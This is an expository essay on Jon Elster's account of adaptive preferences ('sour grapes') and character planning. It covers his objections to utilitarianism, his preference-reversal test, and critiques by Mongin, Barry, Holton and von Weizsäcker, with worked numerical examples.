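# Sour Grapes and Character Planning: Jon Elster on Desires That Adapt to What Is Possible

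## The fox, the grapes and the trouble with judging welfare by satisfied wants

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms because the alternative seems out of reach. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social scientist, gave the idea its standard name in the early 1980s. He also called it "sour grapes", after Aesop's fable, and contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers have long advised. Either process can leave a person content with what they have. Elster held that it matters which process produced the contentment, and that any theory of welfare or justice based only on whether people have what they want cannot account for the difference.

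Elster first published the argument as "Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants", a chapter in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*. In that collection, philosophers and economists argue for and against utilitarianism, the view that the right action or policy is the one that produces the most welfare. A slightly different version of the chapter became the third chapter of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983), and is on pages 110 to 141 of the 2016 Cambridge University Press reissue.

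In the fable, a hungry fox sees grapes hanging high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks away saying that they are sour. In La Fontaine's French version, which opens Elster's chapter "Sour grapes" (2016 edition), the fox calls them too green and fit only for louts, and the poet asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

The fox may be better off believing that the grapes are sour. But suppose someone has to decide who gets the grapes, and goes by what everyone wants. The fox doesn't want any, so by that standard nobody loses anything if he is left out. Yet he thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so his exclusion produced the preference that now seems to justify it. Elster asks why satisfied wants should be the measure of a just distribution when the wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice".

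The fable fits the idea a little loosely, as the philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*. Aesop's fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. A purer case would be a fox who knows they are sweet but has stopped wanting them. That fox has no false belief to correct, so it is much harder to say what, if anything, has gone wrong with him.

### Preferences, feasible sets and two theories of rationality

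Elster used economists' vocabulary for choice. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The feasible set contains the options a person can obtain, or believes they can. Someone without a car may prefer driving to taking the train, and the train to the bus. Their feasible set contains only the train and the bus, so they take the train.

In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), Philippe Mongin spells out this apparatus's assumption that the ranking should not depend on the feasible set. Buying a car gives the commuter a new option, but it should not make them start preferring buses to trains. Economists rely heavily on this assumption because, if tastes stay fixed, they can trace a change in behaviour to a change in prices, income or opportunity. With adaptive preferences, tastes change too. Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*,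 is about people who choose their own constraints. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he presents the new book as the converse, a study of constraints that shape the preferences behind a choice.

Such a change might come about through character planning, which starts from a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and the wish to be free of the craving is a second-order one. The change might also come about through sour grapes, which, as Elster understood it, starts from cognitive dissonance. This is the discomfort of conflicting attitudes or facts, and people tend to reduce it by changing an attitude. Wanting the grapes while knowing that they are out of reach is uncomfortable, and losing the want ends the discomfort. Elster says this happens "behind the back" of the person concerned.

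Whether a person is irrational to lose a desire this way depends on how strict a standard of rationality we use, and Mongin treats Elster's answer as the core of the book. Under what Elster called the thin theory of rationality, consistency is enough. A person's beliefs must not contradict one another, their desires must be consistent, and their action must fit both. The fox easily meets this standard, because he believes the grapes are sour, has no wish for sour grapes, and leaves.

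The broad theory also examines the beliefs and desires themselves. Elster proposed judging them by how they came about. A rational belief comes from sound judgment of the evidence, and a rational desire is autonomous, meaning roughly that it is the person's own. He wanted the theory to stop well short of a complete theory of truth and goodness. Rational beliefs must be more than consistent, but they need not be true, because a careful person can reason well from the evidence and still be wrong. He held, more tentatively, that rational desires must also be more than consistent but need not be morally good.

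Elster drew on several sources for this. He took the theory of dissonance from the American psychologist Leon Festinger. He acknowledged an "immense intellectual debt" to *Le Pain et le Cirque*, the French historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, in which subjects come to glorify the rulers they cannot escape. Amartya Sen, the economist who co-edited the 1982 volume, gave him the idea of ranking one's own preferences and a problem about labourers who move to the city. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had analysed Buddhism as a form of character planning, and "Sour grapes" opens with his remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes, when the illusion he ought to expose is desire itself.

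### Two objections to utilitarianism

In their introduction, Sen and Williams divide utilitarianism into three claims: welfare alone makes a state of affairs good or bad, the welfare of different people adds up to a single total, and the right act is the one with the best consequences by that measure. They complain that persons count in this scheme much as petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. They also raise a worry similar to Elster's, that people living under a harsh regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom, though this lack of desire hardly makes freedom worthless to them.

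Elster criticizes the common view that welfare means getting what one wants. He thought the problem of adapted preferences affected every variety of utilitarianism and some of its rivals. John Rawls, for example, built his theory of justice on "primary goods" such as rights and income, partly to avoid measuring satisfaction. But when one bundle of goods has more income and another has more of something else, Rawls still needs people's preferences to compare them, and those preferences may have adapted to what is possible.

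The objections depend on the distinction between ordinal and cardinal utilitarianism. Ordinal utilitarianism uses only each person's ranking of the options. Cardinal utilitarianism also uses how much satisfaction each person gets, measured on a scale that allows adding across people. Elster thinks any theory of social choice should yield a decision in most important cases and should not clash badly with moral intuitions about particular cases. He argues that ordinal utilitarianism sometimes yields no decision, while cardinal utilitarianism always yields one but sometimes chooses badly.

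Elster was not entirely comfortable with the appeal to intuition. If moral intuitions vary between cultures, it is unclear why a universal theory should respect them, and if they do not vary, they may be a product of biology, which hardly gives them more authority. He still required a theory of justice to respect them, because he could not see how it would do without that requirement.

### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

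Historians had used wages, employment, illness and death rates to argue about whether industrialization made the British better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. Elster's chapter in Sen and Williams adds another variable, the level of people's wants. If wages rose but wants rose faster, a pessimist could say that the standard of living fell because people were more frustrated, while an opponent could say that it rose because people could satisfy more wants than before. Friedrich Engels had taken a third view, that the change was welcome even if material life got worse, because it pulled the masses out of a vegetable existence "not worthy of human beings".

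Elster imagines three states of society to examine how a utilitarian could respond to this problem: a pre-industrial state x, an industrial state y, and a further state z in which industry's benefits are larger or reach more people. Each person i has different wants before and after industrialization, represented by the utility functions uᵢ and vᵢ respectively. The numbers below are made up but meet his conditions.

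| State of society | Total satisfaction, judged by pre-industrial wants (Σuᵢ) | Total satisfaction, judged by industrial wants (Σvᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| x, pre-industrial | 100 | 40 |
| y, industrial | 80 | 70 |
| z, more fully industrial | 85 | 90 |

Before the change, people live in x and prefer it to the other states. Afterwards they live in y, long for z, and would hate to go back to x. They are also less satisfied than people were before, since Σuᵢ(x) is 100 and Σvᵢ(y) is only 70. The example relies only on a familiar sentiment, which Elster has them express as "We were happier before we got these fancy new things".

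An ordinal utilitarian cannot choose between x and y, because people preferred x before their wants changed and prefer y now, and the theory has no rule for which wants to use. Holton, in his preface to *Sour Grapes*, describes the limiting case. If people's wants adapted completely to any situation, every policy would satisfy them equally well, so the instruction to satisfy their wants would give no guidance. Elster's example shows that the problem arises well before adaptation is complete. His industrial workers want z and do not have it, yet the ordinal utilitarian still cannot choose between x and y.

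A cardinal utilitarian can compare 100 with 70 and must recommend x. Elster finds this unacceptable. People in x are content partly because nothing better has ever seemed possible, and when they leave x they acquire wants that are no longer adapted to their circumstances. He counts that as a gain in autonomy. He argues that it cannot be right for the smallest loss of welfare always to outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. Nobody would solve social problems by handing out tranquillizers, and he sees no more reason to welcome people tranquillizing themselves by adapting their wants.

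Holton puts the point differently. He writes that the fox would have done better with the grapes, which is a claim about its welfare. A utilitarian could accept this and adopt a better measure of welfare that counts grapes eaten as well as wants satisfied. Elster's version is harder for a utilitarian to accommodate, because he grants, for the sake of argument, that people in y really are worse off and says that the move from x to y may still be worth it.

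Elster qualifies this in two ways. First, he argues that more frustration than is ideal for happiness may be worth bearing if autonomy requires it, not that frustration is good in itself. A utilitarian could agree with him that happiness requires some unfulfilled wants, and plan for the ideal amount. Second, he does not think that wanting more is always liberating. At some point the pursuit of goods becomes an addiction, though he denies that early industrial Britain had reached that point.

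### Where the argument is weak

Frustration can also come from false hopes. *The American Soldier*, a wartime study of the United States army, found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive expectations created by frequent promotions. Elster suggests another explanation, that soldiers stopped suppressing the desire for promotion once it became a real possibility. A utilitarian can disregard disappointment based on irrational expectations, much like a preference based on a factual mistake, but it is far less clear how they could disregard disappointment that comes from wanting more.

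In the Sen and Williams volume, Elster admits that it is hard to tell which kind the Industrial Revolution produced, because people want improvement more as it seems more likely, and wishful thinking makes it seem more likely the more they want it. A utilitarian could argue that with realistic expectations nobody would have ended up worse off in y. Elster replies that a moral theory should not depend on an empirical question of this kind, and that even a realistic hope of getting ahead may be enough to make people acutely dissatisfied. He says that he is not fully confident in either reply, "and so there is a gap in my argument". This is a real gap in the historical argument, but anyone who accepts that the numbers in the table could describe some possible society still has to answer his objection for that society.

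Brian Barry, the British political philosopher, was less forgiving when he reviewed the book for the *London Review of Books*. He pointed out that hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences are supposed to conflict. A man in 1850 who was asked whether he would trade places with one Joe Higgins of 1750 might say that Higgins had a hard life, but that anyone brought up as Higgins would probably have found it all right. Barry thought it made better sense to ask whether Higgins was happier, but an ordinal utilitarian cannot answer that question. This objection damages the historical example more than the underlying problem, which can occur within one life. Elster also discusses a farm labourer who prefers the countryside while living there, but might prefer the city after moving and the countryside again after returning.

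Barry also asked why a utilitarian should measure want-satisfaction by the absence of unsatisfied wants. If we count satisfied wants instead, a person with many wants, more of them fulfilled than frustrated, ranks above a person with few. On that measure industrial Britain might rank above pre-industrial Britain after all, and welfare and autonomy would conflict less often than Elster supposed. They would still conflict in some cases, since some people will gain new wants without the means to satisfy any of them.

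Barry's most damaging objection in the *London Review* piece is a simpler one. People tend to acquire a taste for what they can get and lose it for what they cannot, and he asks why they shouldn't. He allows that a fox who deceives himself about grapes is irrational. But most adaptation involves no self-deception, and he suggests calling that kind "non-rational but fortunate". Elster cannot answer that adapted desires have causes, because he agrees that all desires do. He needs to say which causes disqualify a desire, but he has no positive account of autonomy to draw on. In the book, autonomous desires are the ones left after removing those with the wrong sort of history.

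Elster ends the 1982 chapter by concluding that "ethics needs history". Two people may rank every option identically and be equally pleased with what they have, but on his view it can still matter that one of them planned to want so little and the other merely ended up that way.

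## Elster's definition of sour grapes and his test for it (1982–1983)

An observer would have to know how each of these two people came to want so little to tell them apart, and people rarely keep a record of that. Elster described the process behind sour grapes in enough detail to distinguish it from similar ones. He also looked for traces it might leave in a person's preferences, so that an observer who had not seen the process could sometimes infer it.

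### How the want goes away

The process starts with the dissonance between wanting something and knowing that it is out of reach. Elster writes that wanting a great many impossible things is "very hard to live with". Without the person deciding anything, the unreachable option then drops in their ranking, often below something they can have, and the dissonance eases.

Elster attributes sour grapes to a drive, a non-conscious force that pushes towards short-term relief, rather than to a decision. Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he badly wanted. If a drive changes his desire, he finds some months later that the job no longer appeals to him, and he can't say when that happened. If he instead notices that he is miserable, understands why, and deliberately tries to want something else, he is acting on a second-order desire, and Elster calls this character planning.

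Elster argues that drives really do differ from second-order desires by pointing to people who want whatever they lack. Someone living in Paris, for example, would rather live in London, but after moving there would rather live in Paris. He calls such preferences counteradaptive. Nobody could choose to have them, so something other than choice must produce them. He says, in an admitted metaphor, that the drive has the person rather than the other way round. This is a good argument that preferences can change with circumstances without anyone planning it. It gives less support to his account of sour grapes, because a drive that makes people want what they lack adds to their frustration, so it can hardly be the same drive that relieves it. Elster seems to need two opposing drives, and he doesn't say when to expect each one.

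Relief from frustration may not be the fox's only motive. *The Politics of Sour Grapes* (2013) argues that he also acts from *amour-propre*, Rousseau's term for self-regard that depends on comparison with others. On this view, failure hurts the fox's pride, and he restores it by disparaging the grapes. La Fontaine's line about louts fits this rather well, since a fox who only wanted to stop craving grapes would have no reason to mention who eats them. If pride is the motive, people should devalue most what they tried and failed to get, whereas trying should matter much less if the motive is frustration.

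### What "behind the back" includes

When Elster says that the change happens behind a person's back, he combines three claims: the person does not notice the change, does not intend it, and undergoes it because the option is unavailable. In his examples all three are usually true, but some can be true without the others.

A pianist who injures her hand may notice her interest in the piano fading week by week, without intending the change or trying to stop it. Someone who gradually picks up their colleagues' taste in music neither notices nor intends the change, but nothing has become unavailable to them. Mongin discusses a harder case from Elster's book, a soldier who asks to go to the front. If he hopes that battle will make him braver, he intends the change but leaves it to a process he does not direct. Mongin describes this as the mechanism of adaptive preferences serving character planning.

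The lack of intention matters most to Elster, who explicitly contrasts a causal process with the intentional shaping of desires. He also needs the link with unavailability, because only that link distinguishes sour grapes from the many other ways people acquire wants they didn't choose. He argues least for the claim that the change goes unnoticed. He introduces it through the metaphor and through his remark that a person who perceives and understands their frustration may set out to change their wants. The pianist perceives and understands hers but doesn't try to change her wants, so it isn't clear where she belongs in his scheme.

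### Overshooting, downgrading and reversal

Elster thought that sour grapes and character planning might differ in their results as well as in how they happen. A person who plans their character can aim to want exactly what they can get, or slightly more, since Elster believed that happiness requires some unfulfilled wants. The drive behind sour grapes works only to relieve discomfort, without a target, so it tends to go too far and produce excessive meekness rather than proper meekness. For example, a clerk who has no hope of becoming a director, but could well become head of a department, stops wanting either post. Elster calls this overshooting, and takes the idea from Veyne.

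Some overshooting may come from mistaken beliefs rather than from the drive itself. Drawing on Tocqueville, Merton and Veyne, Elster suggests that when few people in a society rise, everyone else believes they have no chance of rising, and that once the number passes some threshold, they believe they are almost certain to rise. In the first kind of society, people adapt their wants to a perceived chance of zero, although the true chance is small but real. Better information might then reduce their excessive meekness.

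Mongin considers overshooting one of the book's more promising ideas because it connects a difference in how preferences form with a difference someone might observe. He adds that Elster offers no test of it, and that one would be hard to design because the two processes so often mix. If the soldier at the front becomes excessively indifferent to danger, his case is not evidence for or against the conjecture, because he both planned the change and underwent it.

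Another difference is that in sour grapes people usually downgrade what they can't have, while in character planning they try to upgrade what they can have. Elster's example is a man in a less than perfect marriage, who may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

Mongin points out that this distinction is difficult to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Say the fox values grapes at 10 and raspberries at 6. Raspberries end up ahead by 2 whether he downgrades grapes to 4 or upgrades raspberries to 12. An economist who can only observe which fruit the fox prefers, and by how much, will record the same preferences in both cases. To tell them apart, the economist has to treat the levels themselves as meaningful, so that a fox eating raspberries is better off at 12 than at 6. Elster relies on this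 assumption when he says that planning leaves a person "cardinally better off" than adaptation does.

Comparing the fruit with a third thing, such as how far the fox will walk for it, may show in practice whether he has upgraded raspberries or downgraded the grapes. If he will now walk further for raspberries than he used to, he has probably upgraded them, and if he will walk exactly as far as before, he has probably downgraded the grapes. This works only if his attitude to walking has stayed the same.

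The last mark of adaptation is that it can be reversed, so the desire should return when the option becomes available again. Elster uses this test mainly to distinguish adaptation from learning, since a person who has learned what city life is like doesn't unlearn it by going home. He doesn't think the test is infallible, because addictions are also hard to reverse even though they don't involve learning, and people sometimes lose preferences they acquired by learning.

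### A changed belief or a changed taste

The fable that gave adaptive preferences their popular name is not an example of them under Elster's definitions, because the fox changes only his belief about the grapes, not his taste for sweet ones. Elster acknowledges that La Fontaine's fox is deluded in his perception of the fruit, and he classes such errors as wishful thinking or rationalization, which change how a person sees the situation but not how they evaluate it.

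Elster distinguishes three responses to a missed promotion. If a man says his superiors fear his ability, he has misperceived the situation. If he says the top job isn't worth having anyway, he has changed his preferences. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that a humbler job allows, he is doing what Elster calls character planning.

Choices alone often don't show whether someone's beliefs or desires have changed. Suppose the fox values a sweet grape at 10 and a sour one at −2, and is 90 per cent sure that the grapes are sweet. A grape is then worth 8.8 to him on average. If his confidence falls to 10 per cent, a grape is worth −0.8 and he leaves it alone. But he would also leave it alone if he remained 90 per cent sure and the value he placed on a sweet grape fell from 10 to 0. Someone modelling the fox's behaviour has to decide whether to revise his beliefs or his tastes. *Three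 analyses of sour grapes* compares three formal models of the phenomenon with this kind of problem in view. One could distinguish the two cases by giving the fox a grape, since he will want another if he had only been mistaken about how they taste.

In people, a change in belief is harder to distinguish from a change in taste. Someone who says "The top job isn't worth having" might believe that the job consists of tedious meetings, or might no longer care about status, and may not know which they mean. As *The Politics of Sour Grapes* notes, Elster admits in the book that the versions of the fable are ambiguous and that adaptation and rationalization are sometimes impossible to distinguish. He thinks that in the short run both have the same effect of reducing dissonance.

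A true belief can still be wishful thinking. Elster points out that a man may have good evidence that he is about to be promoted but believe it only because he wants to. He would have believed it even without the evidence. By the same reasoning, even if the grapes really were sour, the fox's belief would still have the wrong cause.

### The preference-reversal test

We can seldom observe how a want formed, so Elster looked for indirect evidence, starting with the idea of freedom. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, had objected to defining freedom as the ability to do what one wants, because a ruler could then make people free by conditioning them out of their desires. Elster replied that only autonomous wants count. He had no general criterion for autonomy, but thought he could at least exclude wants shaped by necessity. By his test, if a person wants to do something, is free to do it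 or not do it, and knows this, the want cannot be sour grapes.

Elster dismisses the case a little too quickly. His dismissal works only if adaptation always ends once the alternatives return, but a prisoner may still prefer his cell after the door is opened.

Elster also allows weaker evidence. A person who wants many things they can't have evidently doesn't adjust their wants to fit their circumstances, which is some reason to trust their other wants. Conversely, if the best thing someone can get is also what they would most like in the whole world, there is reason to suspect sour grapes. But a successful Stoic would fit that description too, and Elster wanted a way to distinguish the Stoic from someone with sour grapes.

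Elster therefore proposes, "quite tentatively", a limit on how far autonomous preferences may change when a person's options do. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and let R₁ and R₂ be the rankings that a person has when facing each of them. Write xP₁y if the person strictly prefers x to y under the first ranking, and yP₂x if they strictly prefer y to x under the second. Then:

> There should be no pair of options x and y for which xP₁y and yP₂x.

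Elster's test applies to any two options, including those the person cannot now have. When the feasible set changes, a strict preference between them may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference must not reverse.

Suppose the fox can at first reach grapes, raspberries and strawberries, and prefers them in that order. Then someone raises the vine, and the fox can reach only the raspberries and strawberries.

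| The fox's ranking once the grapes are out of reach | Result |
|---|---|
| Raspberries, then strawberries, then grapes | Fails: he used to prefer grapes to either berry, and now prefers either berry to grapes |
| Grapes, then strawberries, then raspberries | Fails: the two berries have changed places |
| Grapes and raspberries equal, then strawberries | Passes: his preference for grapes over raspberries has faded to indifference |

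Elster draws the line at reversal because the fox needs only indifference. If raspberries are as good as grapes, a fox who has raspberries has nothing to regret, and a sensible planner would stop there. Ranking raspberries above grapes goes further than the situation requires, so the test is in effect a formal version of overshooting. Reversing his ranking of the two berries he could reach all along doesn't even reduce the fox's frustration, and Elster calls such changes "blatantly irrational".

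He also allows people to distinguish less finely among options they have lost, since they no longer need to, and more finely among options they have just gained.

In Elster's main example, a free civilian would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he might come to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last. He fails Elster's test because he now prefers being a guard to both lives he used to rank above it. If he had instead become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, but still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have taken this as evidence of "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

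### What the test can and cannot detect

The test compares a person's rankings under two feasible sets, so passing it shows at most that one kind of interference has had no visible effect. If an advertiser persuades the fox to prefer strawberries while all three fruits remain in reach, the feasible set never changes and there is nothing to compare. The fox passes, though his new preference may not be his own in any sense Elster would accept.

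The test may not show even that. Suppose that a drive, without any planning, wears down the fox's liking for grapes until he likes them exactly as much as raspberries. He passes the test, as the Stoic does. Conversely, a labourer who moves to the city and discovers that he likes it will fail if he used to prefer the country, though he has only learned something. A planner who talks himself into loving raspberries more than he needed to will also fail. Elster concedes that in most cases one can distinguish adaptation from planning only by looking at how the wants formed.

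The distinction between beliefs and tastes also complicates the test. The fox fails if one of the options is "these grapes", because he now ranks them below raspberries, but passes if the option is "sweet grapes", which he would still choose over anything else. To apply the test to tastes, an observer must describe the options in enough detail that the fox's mistaken beliefs make no difference, which requires already knowing what he believes.

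Mongin raises the problem that people have to rank options they know they cannot obtain. He thinks shoppers can easily rank goods they can't afford, but that it is harder for a civilian to rank two lives inside a camp, and that a villager in 1750 would need a premonition to rank an industrial society that didn't exist yet. Ordinary utilitarianism requires far less information, since it compares only how satisfied people were then with how satisfied they are now.

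Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution is the most awkward one for his test. In it, people preferred pre-industrial society to industrial society before the change and reversed that preference afterwards. The test rules out such a reversal, yet Elster presents the change as a gain in autonomy.

In Elster's defense, he treats the change as a release from adaptation because people now want a more fully industrial society than the one they have, and he takes this to be sufficient proof. He turns to the absence of reversals only when the option people rank best overall is still one they can get. A reversal also involves two rankings, and the earlier one may be the adapted one, so the villagers of 1750 may have been the ones with sour grapes. But then failing the test shows only that a person's circumstances have probably influenced at least one of the two rankings, not whether the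 person's *present* preferences are adaptive.

### A series of improvements that ends in ruin

Preferences can also reverse in the opposite direction, towards whatever is scarce, and the results can be worse than contentment with too little. Elster takes an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) and illustrates it with a sequence of bundles of two goods: (1/2, 3/2), (3/4, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (3/8, 1/4), and so on.

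In a hypothetical example, a woman owns half a unit of bread and one and a half units of wine. Her tastes always shift towards whichever good she has less of. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume she values a unit of that good five times as much as a unit of the other. At each stage, someone offers her the next bundle of bread and wine.

| She has (bread, wine) | Scarcer good | Value to her now | She is offered | Value of the offer to her now |
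|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 3/2) | Bread | 4.0 | (3/4, 1/2) | 4.25 |
| (3/4, 1/2) | Wine | 3.25 | (1/4, 3/4) | 4.0 |
| (1/4, 3/4) | Bread | 2.0 | (3/8, 1/4) | 2.125 |
| (3/8, 1/4) | Wine | 1.625 | (1/8, 3/8) | 2.0 |

She accepts every time. Each exchange adds half to her stock of the good she is short of and takes away two thirds of the other. Then her tastes shift, and she misses what she gave up. After two exchanges she has half of what she started with of both goods, and after four she has a quarter. If the offers continue, she ends up with almost nothing, even though each trade was a good one by the tastes she had when she made it.

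She also fails the reversal test at the first step. While she has the first bundle, she prefers the second, rating it 4.25 and the first 4.0. Once she has the second, her tastes change and she rates the first 8.0 and the second 3.25, so she would go back to the first.

But her tastes depend on what she currently owns, not on what she could obtain. Mongin accuses Elster of confusing the two in the case of Paris and London. The traveller can take the train in either direction whenever he likes, so his location changes but his feasible set does not. Mongin thinks the better counterpart to sour grapes is the grass on the other side of the fence, which looks greener because the fence is there. Elster considers the distinction merely conceptual. He argues that living in the city and living in the country are each a range of possible lives, and that saying a person's situation shapes their preferences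 is shorthand for saying this range does. His reply works for someone who cannot easily leave the city, but not for the traveller, who can leave whenever he likes.

The woman's preferences are counteradaptive, so hers is not a case of sour grapes. The adaptive case is the opposite, a very conservative person whose tastes shift towards whatever she has most of. If this person were offered the same bundles in the reverse order, she would refuse every one, because each would leave her with less of the good she now values most. At (1/4, 3/4) she turns down (3/4, 1/2), and at (3/4, 1/2) she would turn down (1/2, 3/2). Such a series of offers can neither ruin her nor make her richer.

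Elster thought the woman who trades herself into poverty posed an easier moral problem than the conservative. Curing her craving for novelty would make her preferences more autonomous and leave her better off, whereas freeing the conservative might make her more autonomous but less happy.

Von Weizsäcker drew a more favourable conclusion about adaptation. Von Weizsäcker (2005) recalled proving in the 1971 paper that, with two goods, economists could to some extent still judge welfare when tastes change, and that many theorists had doubted whether the result would hold for more than two. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, proved that a series of changes, each an improvement by the tastes of the moment, can never lead back to its starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive. Without adaptive preferences, the trading woman would happily accept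 her original bundle after two exchanges, since it has twice as much of everything, and could then begin the descent again. An earlier draft, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013), had already shown that when such circles are impossible, there is a fixed scale on which every series of improvements leads upwards. Economists can use that scale to judge welfare.

"Adaptive" has a weaker meaning here than in Elster's work. It means that people's tastes lean towards what they are used to, whether or not they notice this or could have had anything else. The theorem gives economists a consistent way to work with such tastes, but Elster did not object to them for being inconsistent. The conservative at (1/4, 3/4) will not make a series of trades she prefers and end up back where she started. But she will refuse to give up a third of her wine to triple her bread, and an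 economist who goes by her preferences will count the refusal as good for her.

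## Character planning and the other ways preferences change (1982–1983)

The conservative who won't give up wine for bread could have acquired her tastes in several ways. She may have tried other combinations and liked this one best. A wine merchant may have spent years persuading her, or she may have trained herself to enjoy what she already had. An economist would record the same refusals in every case. In the 1982 chapter, Elster distinguished such cases by comparing sour grapes with its opposite and with five processes that resemble it. In the book, he added two more, addiction and the weighting of attributes. The full comparison is on pages 112 to 125 of the 2016 edition.

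| Process | Example | How it differs from sour grapes |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the forbidden | A boy wants wine because his parents forbid it | He wants the option more, not less, because he can't have it |
| Learning | A man tries city life and finds that he likes it | He keeps the new preference when he goes home |
| Precommitment | A couple marry to make it harder to leave each other | Their preference limits their options, instead of the limits producing the preference |
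| Manipulation | A ruler trains subjects to want little | Someone else brings the change about on purpose |
| Character planning | A Stoic teaches himself to want only what he can get | He intends the change |
| Weighting of attributes | A woman torn between two jobs starts to care more about the one thing that favours the first | She can still have either job |
| Addiction | A smoker's craving grows with the years | The cigarettes cause the craving, and taking them away makes it worse |
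| Rationalization | The fox sees ripe grapes as green | His belief changes, but his taste does not |

If the boy wants wine only because his parents forbid it, it is hard to say whether the ban harms him, since lifting it would give him the wine but end his wish for it. Elster asks whether we should count being denied the wine as a loss of welfare, or being allowed it as a gain, and points out that an ordinal utilitarian can't answer either question. He adds in a footnote that such cravings may be useful in a broader sense, because people keep trying when their goal keeps shifting.

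Of these entries, the weighting of attributes has the most direct experimental support. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, a study in *Psychological Science*, participants chose between two job offers and rated their attributes before, during and after choosing. Over that time they came to rate the chosen job's attributes more favourably and the rejected job's less favourably. Sometimes a single attribute that clearly favoured one offer set off the shift, but it also happened when no attribute was decisive.

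Lee and Holyoak (2024) had people rate both options while they were still deciding, and the ratings moved apart before anyone reported a choice. Wider gaps were associated with faster, more confident and more consistent choices, and the gap partly closed afterwards. Because people rated whole options, the ratings are better evidence of when preferences changed than of a change in the weight of any one attribute. In both studies, the losing option was still available when people began to think less of it, so they can't have been adapting to its absence.

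Rationalization may need dividing further. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, observes that in different versions of the fable the fox changes his tastes, his beliefs or his frame. In a change of frame, the fox might start to think of the grapes as one small snack among the hundreds he will eat that year. He still likes sweet grapes and knows these are sweet, but missing them no longer bothers him. It's not obvious where this fits in Elster's classification, since the fox has neither misperceived anything nor changed what he likes.

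Manipulation raises a factual question, whether rulers can create the desires they want people to have, and a moral one. Elster answers the moral question by saying that deliberate manipulation of wants "can be condemned out of hand on grounds of autonomy". Unlike manipulation, sour grapes can happen without anyone else wanting the change.

### Precommitment and the marriage problem

Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's own options. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His preferences don't change, so Mongin doesn't count precommitment as preference change at all. It is still relevant here because a person who has shut out every alternative and is content with what remains wants exactly what they can have, which can look like sour grapes.

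Elster asks whether people's wants came before or after their options narrowed. If they wanted something first and then gave up the alternatives, the match between their wants and their options is no cause for suspicion. He applies the same test to political submission. Following Veyne, he thinks subjects usually come to glorify a ruler after they have submitted, so the glorifying doesn't show that they wanted to be ruled. The oppressed may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but this doesn't mean they caused it.

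Marriage is a harder case. Some people marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, while others refuse to marry because they want to be sure that they aren't staying together only because leaving is hard. Elster doubts that anyone can have both kinds of assurance. A couple who married for love may, ten years later, love each other partly because leaving would be so difficult, and their feelings might have changed if it had been easier. He later writes that precommitment creates no difficulties for ethics, since the wants come first and shape the options. His own example suggests that we would also need to know what has sustained those wants since.

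### The farm labourer who moves to the city

Amartya Sen raised the case of the labourer in the 1970s while writing about employment policy. In some countries farm workers earn less than factory workers year after year and still don't move. They may like being their own masters, or they may want things that are cheaper in the countryside. Economists would normally conclude that moving such a labourer to the city reduces his welfare, and that the higher wage has to make up for the loss. Sen objected that people's preferences about where to live mostly come from past experience, and that "an initial reluctance to move does not imply a perpetual dislike". The labourer's reluctance should have less weight the more we expect his tastes to change after he moves.

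As Elster reads this, it seems to permit moving the labourer to the city if he will prefer it once he is there. Elster asks why the labourer would prefer it. He may have learned for the first time what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and given up hoping for anything else.

The explanation matters a great deal for a utilitarian. If the labourer has learned something, a utilitarian can give more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. Elster calls these informed preferences and stresses that they must be the person's own, not those of some superior body. But if the labourer is merely resigned, he would have come to favour whichever place he was sent to. Any policy of moving people would then win their approval afterwards, and a planner wouldn't need to consult their preferences. Elster calls this the "breakdown" of utilitarianism rather than an extension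 of it, at least for the ordinal kind. A cardinal utilitarian can still compare the labourer's satisfaction in the country with his satisfaction in the city.

Adapted wants tend to change back when circumstances do, so if the labourer's old preference came back after the labourer returned, that would be the sign of resignation. The table also includes the restless person, who always prefers the place they are not in.

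| Prefers, while in the country | Prefers, after moving to the city | Prefers, after returning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | City | City | Learning |
| Country | City | Country | Resignation |
| City | Country | City | Wanting whatever he lacks |

None of these explanations is certain, given the exceptions for addiction and for learned preferences that fade. Elster claims only that in sour grapes the return *by itself* is enough to bring the old preference back. To apply this test, an observer has to know whether anything else changed in the meantime, which is some of the historical knowledge the test was supposed to replace.

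Mongin adds the case of a farmer who once worked in the city and returns to the countryside out of nostalgia, and asks whether he is an addict or an informed individual. He could be either, and would behave the same way in both cases. Mongin also treats habit as irreversible, like learning, whereas Elster's 1982 chapter pairs habituation with resignation and treats both as reversible. Because some habits fade in a month and others last for life, we can learn little from a return journey about a labourer who has simply got used to the city, which is probably the most common case.

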